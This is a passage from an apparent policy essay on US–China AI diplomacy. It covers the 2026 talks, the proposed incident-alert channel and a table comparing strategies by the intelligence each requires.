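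Promises about the distant future are even weaker. Delaney considers whether the United States could give its AI systems a rule that they must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. China might find this more convincing than a speech if it could verify that the systems had the rule. But Delaney finds it hard to see what could bind a state once it had overwhelming power, and doubts that Washington would want to constrain itself so tightly.

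There is little sign that anyone is voluntarily slowing AI development. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that President Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up.

### What the US–China talks have produced

In May 2026, Trump and Xi told their officials to set up a channel for talks on AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former American officials then defended the idea, arguing that such talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. China can presumably learn from the talks too.

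On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency". Chinese state media reported only that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed AI issues. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal.

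Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy note in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal agreement on AI. However, both governments then announced a regular dialogue on its risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. In the statements quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called them the "AI Dialogue". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two governments probably meant the same thing, but an official in a hurry could still misread an alert about a "super intelligence incident".

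In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also planned to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing models. A week after the speech, the next round of talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

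By mid-November 2026, the talks had produced plans to exchange warnings and testing methods, but neither government had announced that it would share anything about how capable its unreleased systems were or how fast they were improving. Testing methods are a sensible place to start because they reveal less than test results, and two countries that measure the same things can more easily compare results later.

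An incident channel would be most useful in a crisis like the one in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, whose players could not tell whether China was behind an attack. It would help much less in determining whether China had a secret AGI project. A government that reported an accident with an unreleased model would also reveal that the model existed, which is a reason to expect late or vague reports.

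Crisis communication also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after American aircraft shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary. Kelly and colleagues sensibly suggest that the two governments make a habit of talking before a crisis.

### The strategies compared

The table includes the incident channel, although this channel could support any of the other strategies. The table's entries on errors assume that leaders act on what their intelligence services tell them.

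| Strategy | What a state must know | How soon | Result of a false alarm | Result of a missed warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Whether a rival's AI research has become autonomous | Before the rival's lead becomes decisive | Sabotage of a harmless project, perhaps war | The rival may gain dominance |
| Intervention under Stokes's proposal | Whether China is close to AGI and what it would do with it | Early enough to prepare an attack | A needless attack on a nuclear power | China reaches AGI first |
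| Resilient Equilibrium | The rival's general progress and the source of any attack | Continuously, though some delay is tolerable | Wasted spending, perhaps a faster race | Limited harm if progress is gradual, severe if it is sudden |
| AGI Rideout | Which AI-enabled weapons the rival is developing | In time to build a defence | Spending on unnecessary defences | A period of vulnerability |
| Verified limits on computing power | How the rival uses its declared chips and whether it has others | Before cheating pays off | A false accusation that could end the agreement | A secret project gets ahead |
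| Cartel | What other members sell or release | Before the technology spreads | A dispute between members | Dangerous technology reaches other states or groups |
| Demonstrated restraint | Whether the rival is holding back by choice | Before restraint becomes too costly | An unnecessary return to racing | The restrained state falls behind |
| Incident channel | Whether an incident is real and who caused it | Within hours or days | Brief alarm, which further contact may correct | A lost chance to contain the incident |
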